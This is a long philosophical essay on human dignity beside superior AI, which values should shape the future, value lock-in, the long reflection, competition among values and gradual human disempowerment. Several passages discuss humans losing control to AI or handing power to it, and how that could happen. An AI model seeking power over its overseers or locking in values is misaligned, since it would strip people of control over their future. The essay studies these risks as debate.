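Leo also connects dignity with weakness. A commentary in the National Catholic Register, *Human Dignity and Human Frailty at the Heart of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, quotes him as writing that our experience of "vulnerability, suffering and failure" enables us to recognise the inviolable dignity of every person. Leo claims that frailty helps us see a dignity that is already there, not that it creates that dignity. If it did, curing a disease would make the patient worth less.

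The commentary treats this as a challenge to an age that values people for their productivity and usefulness. It also explains Leo's criticism of transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits, and of posthumanism, which looks beyond the human altogether. On this reading, he rejects the idea that our limits conflict with our value, but not technology itself. According to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, he wants people to "disarm" AI, meaning to prevent it from dominating humanity, free it from monopolistic control and open it to debate.

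Refusing to measure people by their productivity fits older Catholic teaching on work. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II held that work of any kind has value primarily because a person does it. A machine that did a carpenter's job better might take away her customers, but on this view it could not make her carpentry worthless. This is less comforting to someone who has no work. Leo has said that he chose his name partly because Leo XIII defended workers during the industrial revolution, and that AI raises similar new challenges.

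This may be the most secure answer for believers, because no discovery about intelligence could undermine it, but it offers little to anyone who does not believe in God. The claim that machines cannot replace humanity also does not settle how people should treat a machine that could suffer.

### The word "superhuman"

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor also refuses to measure people by their output, but for secular reasons. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, warns that humans could lose control to "superhuman" AI. At a conference in 2023, Vallor asked him how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster.

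Vallor argues that being faster or more accurate than a human is very different from being *more than* human. In her view, the two look alike only to someone who has already reduced humanity to performing tasks. People also feel pain, joy and love, and have some sense of their place in the world, whereas she describes an AI tool as "dark inside". She thinks talk of superhuman AI obscures what we care about in being human and encourages people to value their own agency less.

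AI has become far more capable since she wrote, but better performance alone does not refute her argument. Calculators have long been better than people at long division, and nobody considers them superior beings. Her argument is more vulnerable to the possibility of conscious AI. If a future AI had deeper feelings and better moral judgement than any person, "superhuman" would be a fair description even by her standards, and McMahan's puzzle about supra-persons would apply again.

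Bengio's warning suggests a different reply, that performance still decides who holds power. A system could outbid people or defeat them in a war without feeling anything. Vallor agrees that putting powerful, unreliable AI into critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous, and that such systems urgently need better governance, but she says that one can argue for this without calling them superhuman. She is right, and a less flattering word might even help, but it would not protect anyone from a system that could outplan its overseers. Chimpanzees in sanctuaries and chimpanzees in laboratories have the same moral status, but what happens to them depends on humans. Similarly, people who lost control to AI might have very little safety even though their moral worth was unchanged.

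### Worth and purpose

If humans kept their equal worth beside superior minds, that would affect how others may treat us, but not what we should do with our time. A hospital should take as much care over a retired bus driver as over a surgeon, but the driver may still not know how to spend his days.

Someone who loses her work to AI may fear that she now matters less, and Rawls, Buchanan, Leo and Vallor all give her reasons to reject that. She may also have a different fear, that she has nothing left to do that is worth the effort. Telling her that she still has the same dignity would be true, but it wouldn't help much unless she can find a purpose that doesn't depend on anyone needing her.

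## Which human values to keep, and whether they may change

Anyone who wants human values to govern the future has to say which values, because people disagree with one another and even more with their ancestors. One could hold present values fixed, extend them to what people would want after more thought, or let them drift as they always have.

In the past, values were more or less bound to drift, since no ruler could control what people would believe three centuries later. An obedient superintelligence might be able to enforce one set of values for as long as it ran. That would be lock-in, a state in which particular values or rulers become practically impossible to change.

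One way to compare the policies is to imagine that an earlier society, such as England in 1700, had adopted them. English merchants traded slaves legally, the law gave a husband control of most of his wife's property, and crowds gathered to watch dogs attack a tethered bull. Some people objected. Four settlers in Pennsylvania had signed a protest against slavery in 1688, and Mary Astell published a sharp critique of marriage in 1700. But these critics had very little influence, and enslaved people had even less.

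### Holding present values fixed

A superintelligence that enforced the prevailing values of 1700 would have kept the slave trade, husbands' authority over their wives and bull-baiting, perhaps for ever, even if no one involved was unusually wicked. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that the great wrongs of the past came from prevailing moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources, and were often not obvious even to the victims.

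Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people today are also making serious moral mistakes, which would become permanent if today's values could never change. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists see people destroying ecosystems, and those who care about the global poor see millions of children dying of preventable diseases. These groups may not all be right, but each thinks that most people accept something terrible. Moorhouse and MacAskill's own main example is animal farming, which they think may cause enough suffering to outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare.

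People still have reason to hold on to their values tightly, because they could lose so much by letting go. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He imagines a civilization with nearly all our values except boredom, which finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time, throughout the universe it can reach. Leaving out a different value could be just as ruinous. Minds that wanted to feel discovery and love, but did not care whether either was real, would live in something like Nozick's experience machine. Minds that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries without anyone being conscious to enjoy them.

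Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence repeating the same thing forever would have no reason to think it was wasting its time. An efficient agent explores for as long as searching is worthwhile, then sticks with the best option it has found. Evolution happened to give humans a desire for novelty for its own sake, and a mind without that desire could repeat something a billion times without seeing a problem.

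These examples are narrower than the conclusion. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's point that they all involve quite specific changes. Removing boredom altogether is a large change, whereas a civilization that got bored half as easily as we do might only rewatch more films. The claim that endless bliss would be worthless is also disputable, since hedonists could think it splendid and some of Carlsmith's friends would accept such a future.

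Even if value is fragile, that does not mean people should keep it fixed. Yudkowsky wants the future to inherit human "metamorals" as well as morals, by which he seems to mean the standards people use to revise their morals. He says he would have no problem with a galaxy of strange beings whose lives he could never understand, but he fears change that would not count as an improvement by any human standard.

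### Extending values to what people would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already proposed a way to let values improve. He starts from a simple case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would have asked for his "volition". He proposes that a superintelligence work out the volition of humanity, roughly as follows:

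1. Model the minds of everyone alive, in as much detail as the task needs.
2. Predict what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but wishes he were free of hatred, the killing drops out.
3. Predict how these people would influence one another, since nobody forms values in a padded cell.
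4. Look for wishes that agree. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%.
5. Act where the agreement is strong and the prediction reliable, but demand less of both before preventing something than before bringing it about.
6. Replace the whole procedure if people's idealised selves would prefer a different one.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. In that case, the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying any. Before finishing the essay, Yudkowsky began to doubt whether the rules about agreement belonged in the starting procedure.

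The procedure counts everyone now alive, and its programmers get no more say than anyone else. It leaves out animals, the dead and people not yet born, unless the living would want to include them. Yudkowsky would let the idealised majority decide later whether to admit chimpanzees. He concedes that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He would not try to prevent this with a built-in list of rights, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. One safeguard he considers is a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or shut the AI down.

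It is just as unclear how to idealise people. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wonders whether the patterns in a mathematical game will die out. If someone taught the hunter everything the scientist knows, his new wishes might be what he had really wanted all along, or they might be the wishes of a different person. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, but he does not mind this as long as people end up somewhere nice to live.

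People's wishes might also fail to converge. Yudkowsky expects more agreement than exists today, partly because many disputes depend on mistakes of fact, and partly because hatreds tend to cancel out while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. If no agreement appears, he would conclude that humanity does not want anything in the relevant sense. He would let the programmers try a few other definitions, but if those also failed, the AI should stop safely instead of inventing an answer. Stopping would be honest, but people would then have to find some other policy, perhaps while less scrupulous developers built something else.

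If England had used this procedure in 1700 and counted everyone in the world, it would have included enslaved people, whose wish to be free was strong and clear. Their opposition to slavery would also have carried extra weight, because the procedure requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Better knowledge would have removed some excuses for slavery, such as false beliefs about Africans' intelligence. If the procedure had counted only Englishmen with property, the result would have depended much more on how it idealised them.

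Women might have done well too, since they were about half of humanity and many beliefs about what they could not do were false. But a man of 1700 who wanted to be a better person may have wanted to be a firmer head of his household, and his wife may have wanted to be more obedient. Making them more like the people they wished they were could have strengthened the hierarchy. The bulls would have had no say, and learning more facts might not have helped them much, because most people surely knew that a bull feels pain when a dog bites it, much as people today know that pigs feel pain.

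### Letting values drift

Robin Hanson, an economist who debated the future of AI with Yudkowsky online in late 2008, thinks that people who worry about the values of AI are seeking too much control over the future. As Carlsmith reports it, Hanson objects that future humans will by default also have values very different from ours. Each generation's values would have alarmed its ancestors. If such a difference disqualified AI from shaping the future, it would also disqualify our great-great-grandchildren.

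Yudkowsky also considers it guaranteed that something about the far future would horrify us, however well things go. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He therefore doubts that people today should have a veto over the far future.

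Hanson's argument counters the view that unfamiliar values are bad because they are unfamiliar, but it does not show that all unfamiliar values are equally acceptable. Every change in values since 1700 had to be accepted by people, or at least by their children, and nearly all of them felt pain, cared about their families and got bored. An AI's values need not be accepted by anyone like that. In the imagined year 2300, when an AI is turning Mercury into crystals, the prevailing values have changed enormously without any human being persuaded to adopt them.

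The human filter is not very reliable either. The slave trade grew for much of the eighteenth century, and Britain did not ban it until 1807. British women could not vote on the same terms as men until 1928. Parliament outlawed bull-baiting in 1835, but tens of billions of farmed animals a year now live in misery, a scale that was impossible in 1700. So drift eventually led to much better treatment of enslaved people and women, though only after several generations, and arguably to worse treatment of animals.

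The result of this test also depends on who is judging. We approve of the changes since 1700 partly because they produced us, and a society that had drifted towards more slavery would probably have approved of its own changes too. But we do not rely only on hindsight to condemn slavery, since its victims objected at the time. Victims' complaints are a better guide than descendants' approval, though they are less help with animals, which cannot argue, or with people who have learned to accept their position.

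### When other people are the threat

If small differences in values can ruin the future, AI is not the only danger. Carlsmith takes this idea further than Yudkowsky does. He uses "atheism" to mean a refusal to trust that things will turn out well unless someone with the right values is steering. Yudkowsky doesn't trust nature or intelligence to make things turn out well, but he places some trust in human hearts. Carlsmith asks what justifies this exception.

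The argument for fragility relies on the idea that two goals can recommend the same things in ordinary life but very different things when someone pursues each as hard as possible. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. Both would support a hospital. But with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might empty it of life. Classical utilitarians could even disagree among themselves about exactly what perfect pleasure is, and each side might then regard galaxies filled with the other's version as nearly worthless.

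By the same reasoning, you could not trust your friends with the universe, or even yourself next year, since you might read a book or fall in love and never have exactly the same values again. You could trust only your present self. Carlsmith does not recommend this view. He thinks that a great many humans would do far better than an AI that wanted only paperclips. One possible reply is that human values would converge on reflection, which he calls a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. Another objection, from a comment published with his essay, is that if adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for each of us, which is hard to believe.

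Much of the trouble comes from assuming that somebody will become dictator of the universe and then optimise it without limit. As Carlsmith points out, people have lived together peacefully by relying on laws, on checks and balances, and on their neighbours not having absolute power, rather than by having exactly the same values. So the danger depends partly on the balance of power. But a balance among AIs that wanted only paperclips, staples and thumbtacks would be little comfort, so some of the power needs to be held by those with decent values.

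In another essay in the same series, Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who like to spend their money on paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, just as it leaves stamp collectors alone. A paperclip-making AI is frightening largely because it would kill everyone for their atoms. This suggests that people could fix a few rules about how to treat others and let most other values vary. But such rules depend on who counts as a person and what counts as property. In 1700, a rule against interfering with someone's property would have protected the slave owner. Carlsmith adds that nobody may abuse children or digital minds, even on their own property. That is surely right, but it requires a judgement about who counts, and England in 1700 got that judgement wrong.

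### The generation that decides

In *The Abolition of Man*, the Christian writer C. S. Lewis (1943) raised a different objection to choosing values for the future. He imagined one generation gaining enough control over human nature to decide the values of everyone who came after. He called the few people in charge the "conditioners". Later generations might have wonderful machines, but they would be weaker than their ancestors, because the conditioners would have decided in advance how they would use those machines.

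Lewis did not object to teachers shaping the young, as they have always tried to do, because he thought they were passing on an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, that bound them as well as their pupils. They were like grown birds teaching young birds to fly. The conditioners would no longer believe in such a law, so they would be more like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

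In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith (2024) likens the programmers in Yudkowsky's proposal to the conditioners. Even if everyone alive took part in the decision, they would be a tiny minority of the people it affected. They also couldn't avoid the problem by refusing to choose, because alignment already involves deliberately shaping the values of AI systems.

But Carlsmith denies that shaping future values has to be tyranny. Suppose you create Bob, who will love joy, instead of Alice, who will love paperclips. This is very different from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain while she sleeps. Bob is no less free because you foresaw his choices, since he still chooses for his own reasons. If all influence on values were tyranny, ordinary parents would be tyrants, because small children do not yet have settled values for their parents to respect. Carlsmith also notes that even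 if life without an objective moral law would be as grim as Lewis feared, this would not be evidence that the law exists.

This is a good answer, but on its own it permits too much. With the right technology, a slave owner of 1700 could have created people who loved being slaves. He would not have altered anyone against their will, and each of them would have chosen to serve. Something would still have gone badly wrong, either with the values he gave them or with his reasons for choosing them. Carlsmith himself says that the difference between creating people and altering them does not solve every such problem. Lewis's worry is also more serious if the founding generation makes its choice permanent than if later generations can reconsider it.

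### How far short a good future could fall

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a future where nothing has gone obviously wrong could miss most of what was possible. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, living freely and at peace, with little animal suffering and nature restored. This society might still treat digital minds as property, for example, or misunderstand what makes a life go well, and its inhabitants might never notice.

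They suggest that the value of a future may be more like a product than a sum. Suppose it depends on five factors, such as happiness, freedom, variety, fairness to digital minds and the number of lives, and that each of these reaches half its best level. Multiplying them gives:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125

If the future's value is the product of five factors and each reaches 50%, the future achieves about 3% of the possible value, whereas an equally weighted average would give 50%. One bad failure could do the same damage, since four perfect factors and one at 3% also multiply to 3%. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a case where each factor varies randomly and independently between 0 and 1. The average future again achieves about 3%, and a future better than three-quarters of the others achieves only 3.4%.

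Moorhouse and MacAskill define these percentages using gambles. A future worth 3% is exactly as good as a 3% chance of one of the best feasible futures and a 97% chance of near-term extinction. A 4% chance of the best, with extinction otherwise, would therefore be better, though they add that this doesn't necessarily make it right to take the gamble. Few people would prefer such a gamble to a world that was half as happy, free and fair as it could be, which is some evidence that most people do not think value multiplies in this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own intuitions favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a small chance of something better, but they think those intuitions are mistaken.

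Multiplying factors makes sense when the lack of one makes the others worthless. If only experiences matter, a universe without consciousness scores zero however large it is. Multiplying is the wrong model when one good can make up for the lack of another. A world with superb music would not lose half its value because its painting was mediocre. Two negative numbers also have a positive product, so a future with negative scores for both happiness and freedom could be rated as good. The result also depends on how many factors are listed. If the same future scores half on every factor, its total is about 3% with five factors and 0.1% with ten.

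The expected value of the future also depends on whether the factors vary independently. Suppose each of the five has an even chance of being perfect or worthless. The average future then achieves about 3% of the possible value if the factors are independent, but 50% if they are all perfect or all worthless together.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also examine which moral views are hard to satisfy. They call a view "easygoing" if many futures reach at least half the value of the best feasible one, and "fussy" if very few do unless people deliberately aim for the best.

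| How the view measures value | What it takes to reach half the best |
|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Putting most of the reachable universe to almost exactly the best use |
| The value of the whole universe has a ceiling | Much the same, because humanity's share is probably too small to bring the ceiling near |
| Humanity's own contribution has a low ceiling, with good and bad things counted separately | Almost no bad things, since using one part in 10²² of resources badly could be too much |
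| Humanity's own contribution has a low ceiling, with bad things subtracted from good ones first | A modest surplus of good over bad |

Only a view like the one in the last row is easygoing, and it has a strange consequence. If happiness and misery exactly balanced across millions of galaxies, the whole would be no better than extinction, yet adding a single pleasant solar system would make this a mostly great future. If such a view sets no limit on how bad things can get, it may also favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

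The argument that a good future could still fall far short of the best one covers only views that can rank any two futures and put numbers on the difference. If many good futures are simply different, with none better than the rest, there may be no single best future to fall short of. A future can also fall short of the best and still be good. A common-sense utopia would be a wonderful place to live, yet on a view that values resources without limit it would achieve less than a twenty-billionth of what was possible, because it would occupy one solar system out of 20 billion reachable galaxies. Yudkowsky, however, thinks that a civilization without boredom would be nearly worthless.

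If a fussy view is right, holding present values fixed would almost certainly miss the target, and nothing would guide drifting values towards it. Reflection offers more hope, but only if it corrects many mistakes. Commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, Carl Shulman argued that if value is the product of many fragile factors, people who improve some of them will still get others wrong, leaving the future far worse than the best one. MacAskill replied that this holds for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five. If five factors are each at 50% of their maximum, perfecting one raises the total only from about 3% to 6%, while raising all five to 90% brings it to 59%.

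The ability to notice and correct mistakes is one of the few things that could plausibly improve all the factors together. England in 1700 was wrong about slavery, women and animals. It was able to correct these mistakes because it had printing presses and dissenters, and nobody had the power to silence them permanently.

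## The case for leaving the decision to a later, wiser society

Few people in the England of 1700 could have described a good society, since most of them were wrong about slavery, women or animals. But they could have left their descendants free to do better. Several philosophers think people today are in a similar position. They argue that we are probably wrong about many important things without knowing which. Superintelligence may also let people make choices that nobody can undo. Anyone who settled humanity's long-term future now would probably make some serious mistake permanent, so the task now is to keep the choices open for people who understand more.

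The premise about ignorance is fairly easy to accept. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that, although he was a moral philosopher, he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

The premise about permanence depends on lock-in being possible. Tyrannies have ended because rulers died, heirs quarrelled, soldiers refused to fire, or grandchildren stopped believing what their grandparents had. An obedient superintelligence could remove most of these causes. It could store its founders' instructions exactly, compare many copies to catch errors, and run an army and a police force that never doubted their orders. A constitution written with good intentions could also cause lock-in if nobody could amend it, and so could a treaty dividing up the galaxies.

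### The long reflection and viatopia

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People would first reach "existential security", where the risk of extinction or any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects is low and stays low. They would then hold the long reflection, a period of open argument about which future would be best, and only afterwards try to achieve it. Ordinary life would continue during the reflection, but irreversible steps, such as remaking human nature, would have to wait.

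MacAskill describes a similar period in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), with more emphasis on experiment. He wants many cultures and political systems to exist side by side, with people free to argue and to move between them. To prevent anyone from locking in their values, people may have to lock in some institutions that protect debate, which he calls the lock-in paradox. He doubts that anything like the long reflection will happen, and treats it as an ideal to approximate.

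He has since proposed a looser goal. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a post from the research organisation where he works, he defines "viatopia" as a state in which "society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes", whatever those turn out to be. He suggests four conditions:

- Existential risk is very low.
- Many different moral points of view can flourish.
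- Many possible futures are still open.
- People make major decisions through thoughtful, reflective processes.

This seems less demanding than a long reflection, because people don't have to stop what they are doing or ever agree on a final answer. MacAskill avoids anything more specific partly because some utopian movements of the twentieth century did extraordinary harm. The conditions still exclude a good deal, including the imagined world of 2300, where an AI looks after contented people while it turns Mercury into crystals. People in that world are safe, but they aren't reflecting on the major decisions.

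In reply to Faggella's search for a worthy successor, Carlsmith says he thinks the right successor to present-day humanity is a wiser civilisation, rather than a particular kind of machine. But people would find it difficult to recognise wisdom greater than their own. Some signs of it might be that a civilisation looks for its mistakes, listens to those it has hurt, and can still change course. Agreement with us can't be the test, because a wiser England would have disagreed with the England of 1700.

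### Why reflection may not bring agreement

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and Moorhouse reject an assumption shared by many people who like these proposals, that with enough time and good advice, most of humanity would come to want roughly the right things. They ask whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would both reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and care enough to pursue it. A surprising number of readers of their drafts thought so. Some expected that even a global dictator would probably work out what was best and do it.

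People already agree on the value of many things, such as health, wealth and freedom. But these are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement may not last once everybody has plenty of them. Carlsmith's classical and negative utilitarians, for example, could both support a hospital but would do very different things with unlimited power. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection so far to a walk of ten metres. Two people who set out from the same spot in different directions will still be close together at that point, but perhaps not after a hundred miles.

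Some of the agreement also comes from pressure. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after the American government had spent years trying to suppress it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Advice from a superintelligence could help by clearing up factual disputes and bad reasoning, but people might still ignore it. Most people would buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after a million years of reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead. Explaining the arguments to them might not change their minds, just as a modern lawyer could not easily persuade a Sumerian priest that online privacy was important.

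MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously the idea that abundance might make people more generous, because there is only so much that anyone can usefully spend on themselves. But they point out that billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion that their wealth of about $16 trillion should earn. Some selfish wants also have no limit, such as wanting to own galaxies as collector's items or to have more shrines than a rival.

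Their main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, the correct view may well strike us as alien, and people might avoid learning it, or learn it and not act on it. If there are no such truths, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even classical utilitarians who agreed about what perfect pleasure is would have to agree on which physical structures produced it most efficiently.

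The dilemma is less worrying if a good future is easy to achieve. People who agree only roughly about morality could still agree to avoid slavery, torture and extinction, and on many ordinary views that would be most of what mattered. The dilemma is a serious problem for those who accept Moorhouse and MacAskill's earlier argument that small moral errors can lose most of the future's value.

### Trading instead of agreeing

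MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in bargaining. If most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a minority want as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Similarly, a minority who cared about digital minds could offer an indifferent majority something in return for treating those minds well. Groups could also share what they built, for example by creating beings who were both very happy and very wise. Superintelligence might make such deals easier to find and enforce.

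A deal works best when the parties want different things. Two people who each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. If several groups each want as many resources as possible for one exact purpose, a deal may do no better than dividing the resources among them.

Threats are a more serious problem, because somebody who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless somebody who does care hands over resources. If bad things count for more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the value of the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that any legal system could reliably prevent threats and also be stable and acceptable to everyone. Trade also requires somebody with good values to have something to trade, so it may fail if a handful of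 people hold all the power.

MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survived, would on average be worth less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in this essay, including those about trade, led him to raise that estimate to between 5% and 10%. On his view, a society with time to reflect and bargain would probably still lose most of the possible value, but it would do much better than a society without that time.

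### What waiting costs, and who decides meanwhile

Delay means that some people die who could have been saved. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and a superintelligence that arrived ten years sooner might save a large share of those who would otherwise die in that decade. On the total view the loss is much larger, because every year of delay is a year in which distant stars burn without supporting anyone. Bostrom made this point in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), but he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. By his estimate, a total utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

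That reply will not move somebody who cares only about people already alive. For them, the better reply is that a long reflection need not hold up medicine. People could cure cancer and still leave the Andromeda galaxy alone for a thousand years. The expansion of the universe puts only a few of the billions of reachable galaxies permanently out of reach each year, so waiting a thousand years would lose only a tiny fraction of them. Pursuing cures while postponing the larger decisions is harder if the cures depend on the same superintelligence that makes lock-in possible. Some people would then die because others were being careful. Amodei knows this better than most and still wants AI companies to slow down.

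Somebody also has to stop impatient people from acting early. If one company or country could settle the future by itself, a long reflection would last only as long as others could stop that company or country. Hanson has criticized the long reflection partly because it seems to need something like a world government, which might never give up its power. A narrower authority would be less dangerous. Governments could agree to veto only a short list of irreversible acts, share the veto among many parties, and require those parties to renew the agreement every few decades. But AI systems would probably do much of the enforcing, so the arrangement would be only as trustworthy as those systems.

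Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that the leading laboratories plan any such arrangement. In *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that their plans amount to letting AIs take charge and hoping it goes well. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, people may hand over power before any reflection begins, and a later society could reconsider only if the AIs allowed it.

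Keeping choices open is not neutral either. A society that debated factory farming for a century without changing anything would in effect have sided with continuing it. Someone who wants humanity to die out voluntarily would also not get their way, since the long reflection rules out steps like extinction. And a believer who thinks God has already settled how people should live may see centuries of open debate as disobedience.

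Defenders of leaving the decision to a later society can reply that this policy takes fewer sides than the alternatives, and that people who lose an argument this century could still win it in the next. This is true, but it does not help the animals in factory farms today. A more helpful reply is that most reforms are reversible. A society could ban factory farming tomorrow and lift the ban if it proved to be a mistake, so uncertainty about the distant future is a poor excuse for tolerating factory farming now.

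### Whether good values can survive competition

A wise society might make excellent decisions and then lose control to a less scrupulous rival. Carlsmith examined this danger in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*. He thinks that biological humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost all work once technology is advanced enough, but that human values might still compete. A parent who hires a guard for her children doesn't have to be good at fighting. Similarly, AIs could earn money and fight wars on behalf of people, who would spend the proceeds on whatever they cared about.

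This case depends on what the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. Suppose a utilitarian is competing with an AI that wants only paperclips. The utilitarian can copy everything the AI does to gain resources, and behave differently only at the end, when the utilitarian makes happy minds and the AI makes paperclips. If such copying is always possible, good values carry no special disadvantage.

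Some competition harms everybody involved, as when two countries build weapons that neither wants. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because all sides would prefer to stop and better technology may help them make binding agreements. He is more worried about agents with "locust-like" values, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next. Even the paperclip-maker would think this a terrible waste, but nobody could bargain with the locusts to prevent it, because they want only to expand.

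A 1% advantage could matter a great deal. A civilisation travelling at half the speed of light would take a billion years to cross 500 million light years, and one travelling 1% faster would arrive about ten million years earlier. The locusts would win on these terms if several things were true:

- Somebody creates them, or selection gradually produces them, and nobody stops them while they are weak.
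- Burning resources really does make expansion faster.
- Whoever arrives first keeps what they find, or attackers can seize it cheaply.
- The contest lasts long enough for small advantages to add up.

Nobody knows whether the physics is like this. One commenter on the talk thought it about 80% likely that defending resources in space is much easier than attacking them, in which case ignoring locusts would lose only around 20% of the future's expected value. Easy defence protects galaxies that somebody already holds, but it also means that reaching the unclaimed ones first matters more. This is a problem for a long reflection, because the people who stayed at home to think would be among the last to leave.

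Locusts are an extreme case, but good values could also be at a disadvantage for more familiar reasons. Agents who refuse to lie or steal may lose to those who don't, and agents who protect frail humans give their enemies something to threaten. Agents who never stop to ask whether a strategy causes suffering can act sooner. Carlsmith is unimpressed by the reply that free societies have competed well so far, because a century or so of success is not much evidence about every political system that advanced AI might make possible.

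Carlsmith's countermeasure is to prevent some of the competition. People could ban the creation of locust-like agents, and limit space settlement, reproduction, military power or even technological progress. He calls this "scary stuff" and compares it to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A government strong enough to enforce such limits everywhere could become totalitarian. It could also be incompetent, or end learning and experiment, which would defeat the purpose of waiting for a wiser society. It would have to guard against changes in its own values too, because any faction that cared slightly more about power for its own sake would tend to gain power. Restraint would also leave people weaker if they met an expanding civilisation from elsewhere in the universe, though Carlsmith suspects there are none nearby.

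A locust world might not be completely worthless. Its inhabitants would need intelligence to build spaceships and outthink rivals, and consciousness might come with being an intelligent agent that can reflect on itself. They might also form something like an ecosystem, with endless variety. Carlsmith finds it harder to believe that pleasure or kindness to the weak would survive. He concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, despite the risks, because unconstrained competition could be really bad.

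### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control much sooner than this, and without anyone wanting to consume galaxies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread through. If AI can fill these roles better, every firm or ministry that replaces people with AI gains an advantage over those that don't, and has less reason to care what people want.

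People could permanently lose their influence over the future without any AI plotting against them. They might still vote and own shares, but "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that these formal powers are likely to weaken too, because losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend the others. For example, companies run by AI could lobby for laws that suited them, while AI-made culture persuaded voters that the laws were fine.

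Carlsmith thinks his framework captures what is frightening about gradual disempowerment. Even if aligning AI put no one at a competitive disadvantage, caring about humans might, because competitors could choose not to. His main remedy for mutually harmful competition is coordination, which is more likely to work against gradual disempowerment than against locusts because managers and voters mostly don't want to lose their influence. But they would have to coordinate while they still had that influence. A long reflection that began after human influence had faded might change nothing, however thoughtful it was.

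The argument is less certain if ownership is secure. Retired people and landlords often do well without working because courts protect their property. But those courts belong to societies that still depend on human workers and voters, so their example is limited evidence about a society that doesn't.

### A current attempt to buy time

The leading laboratories began proposing ways to slow down in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei called for companies to improve AI's capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei's follow-up proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI from taking over all the work of improving AI.

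OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in one respect by arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future. They warn that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026).

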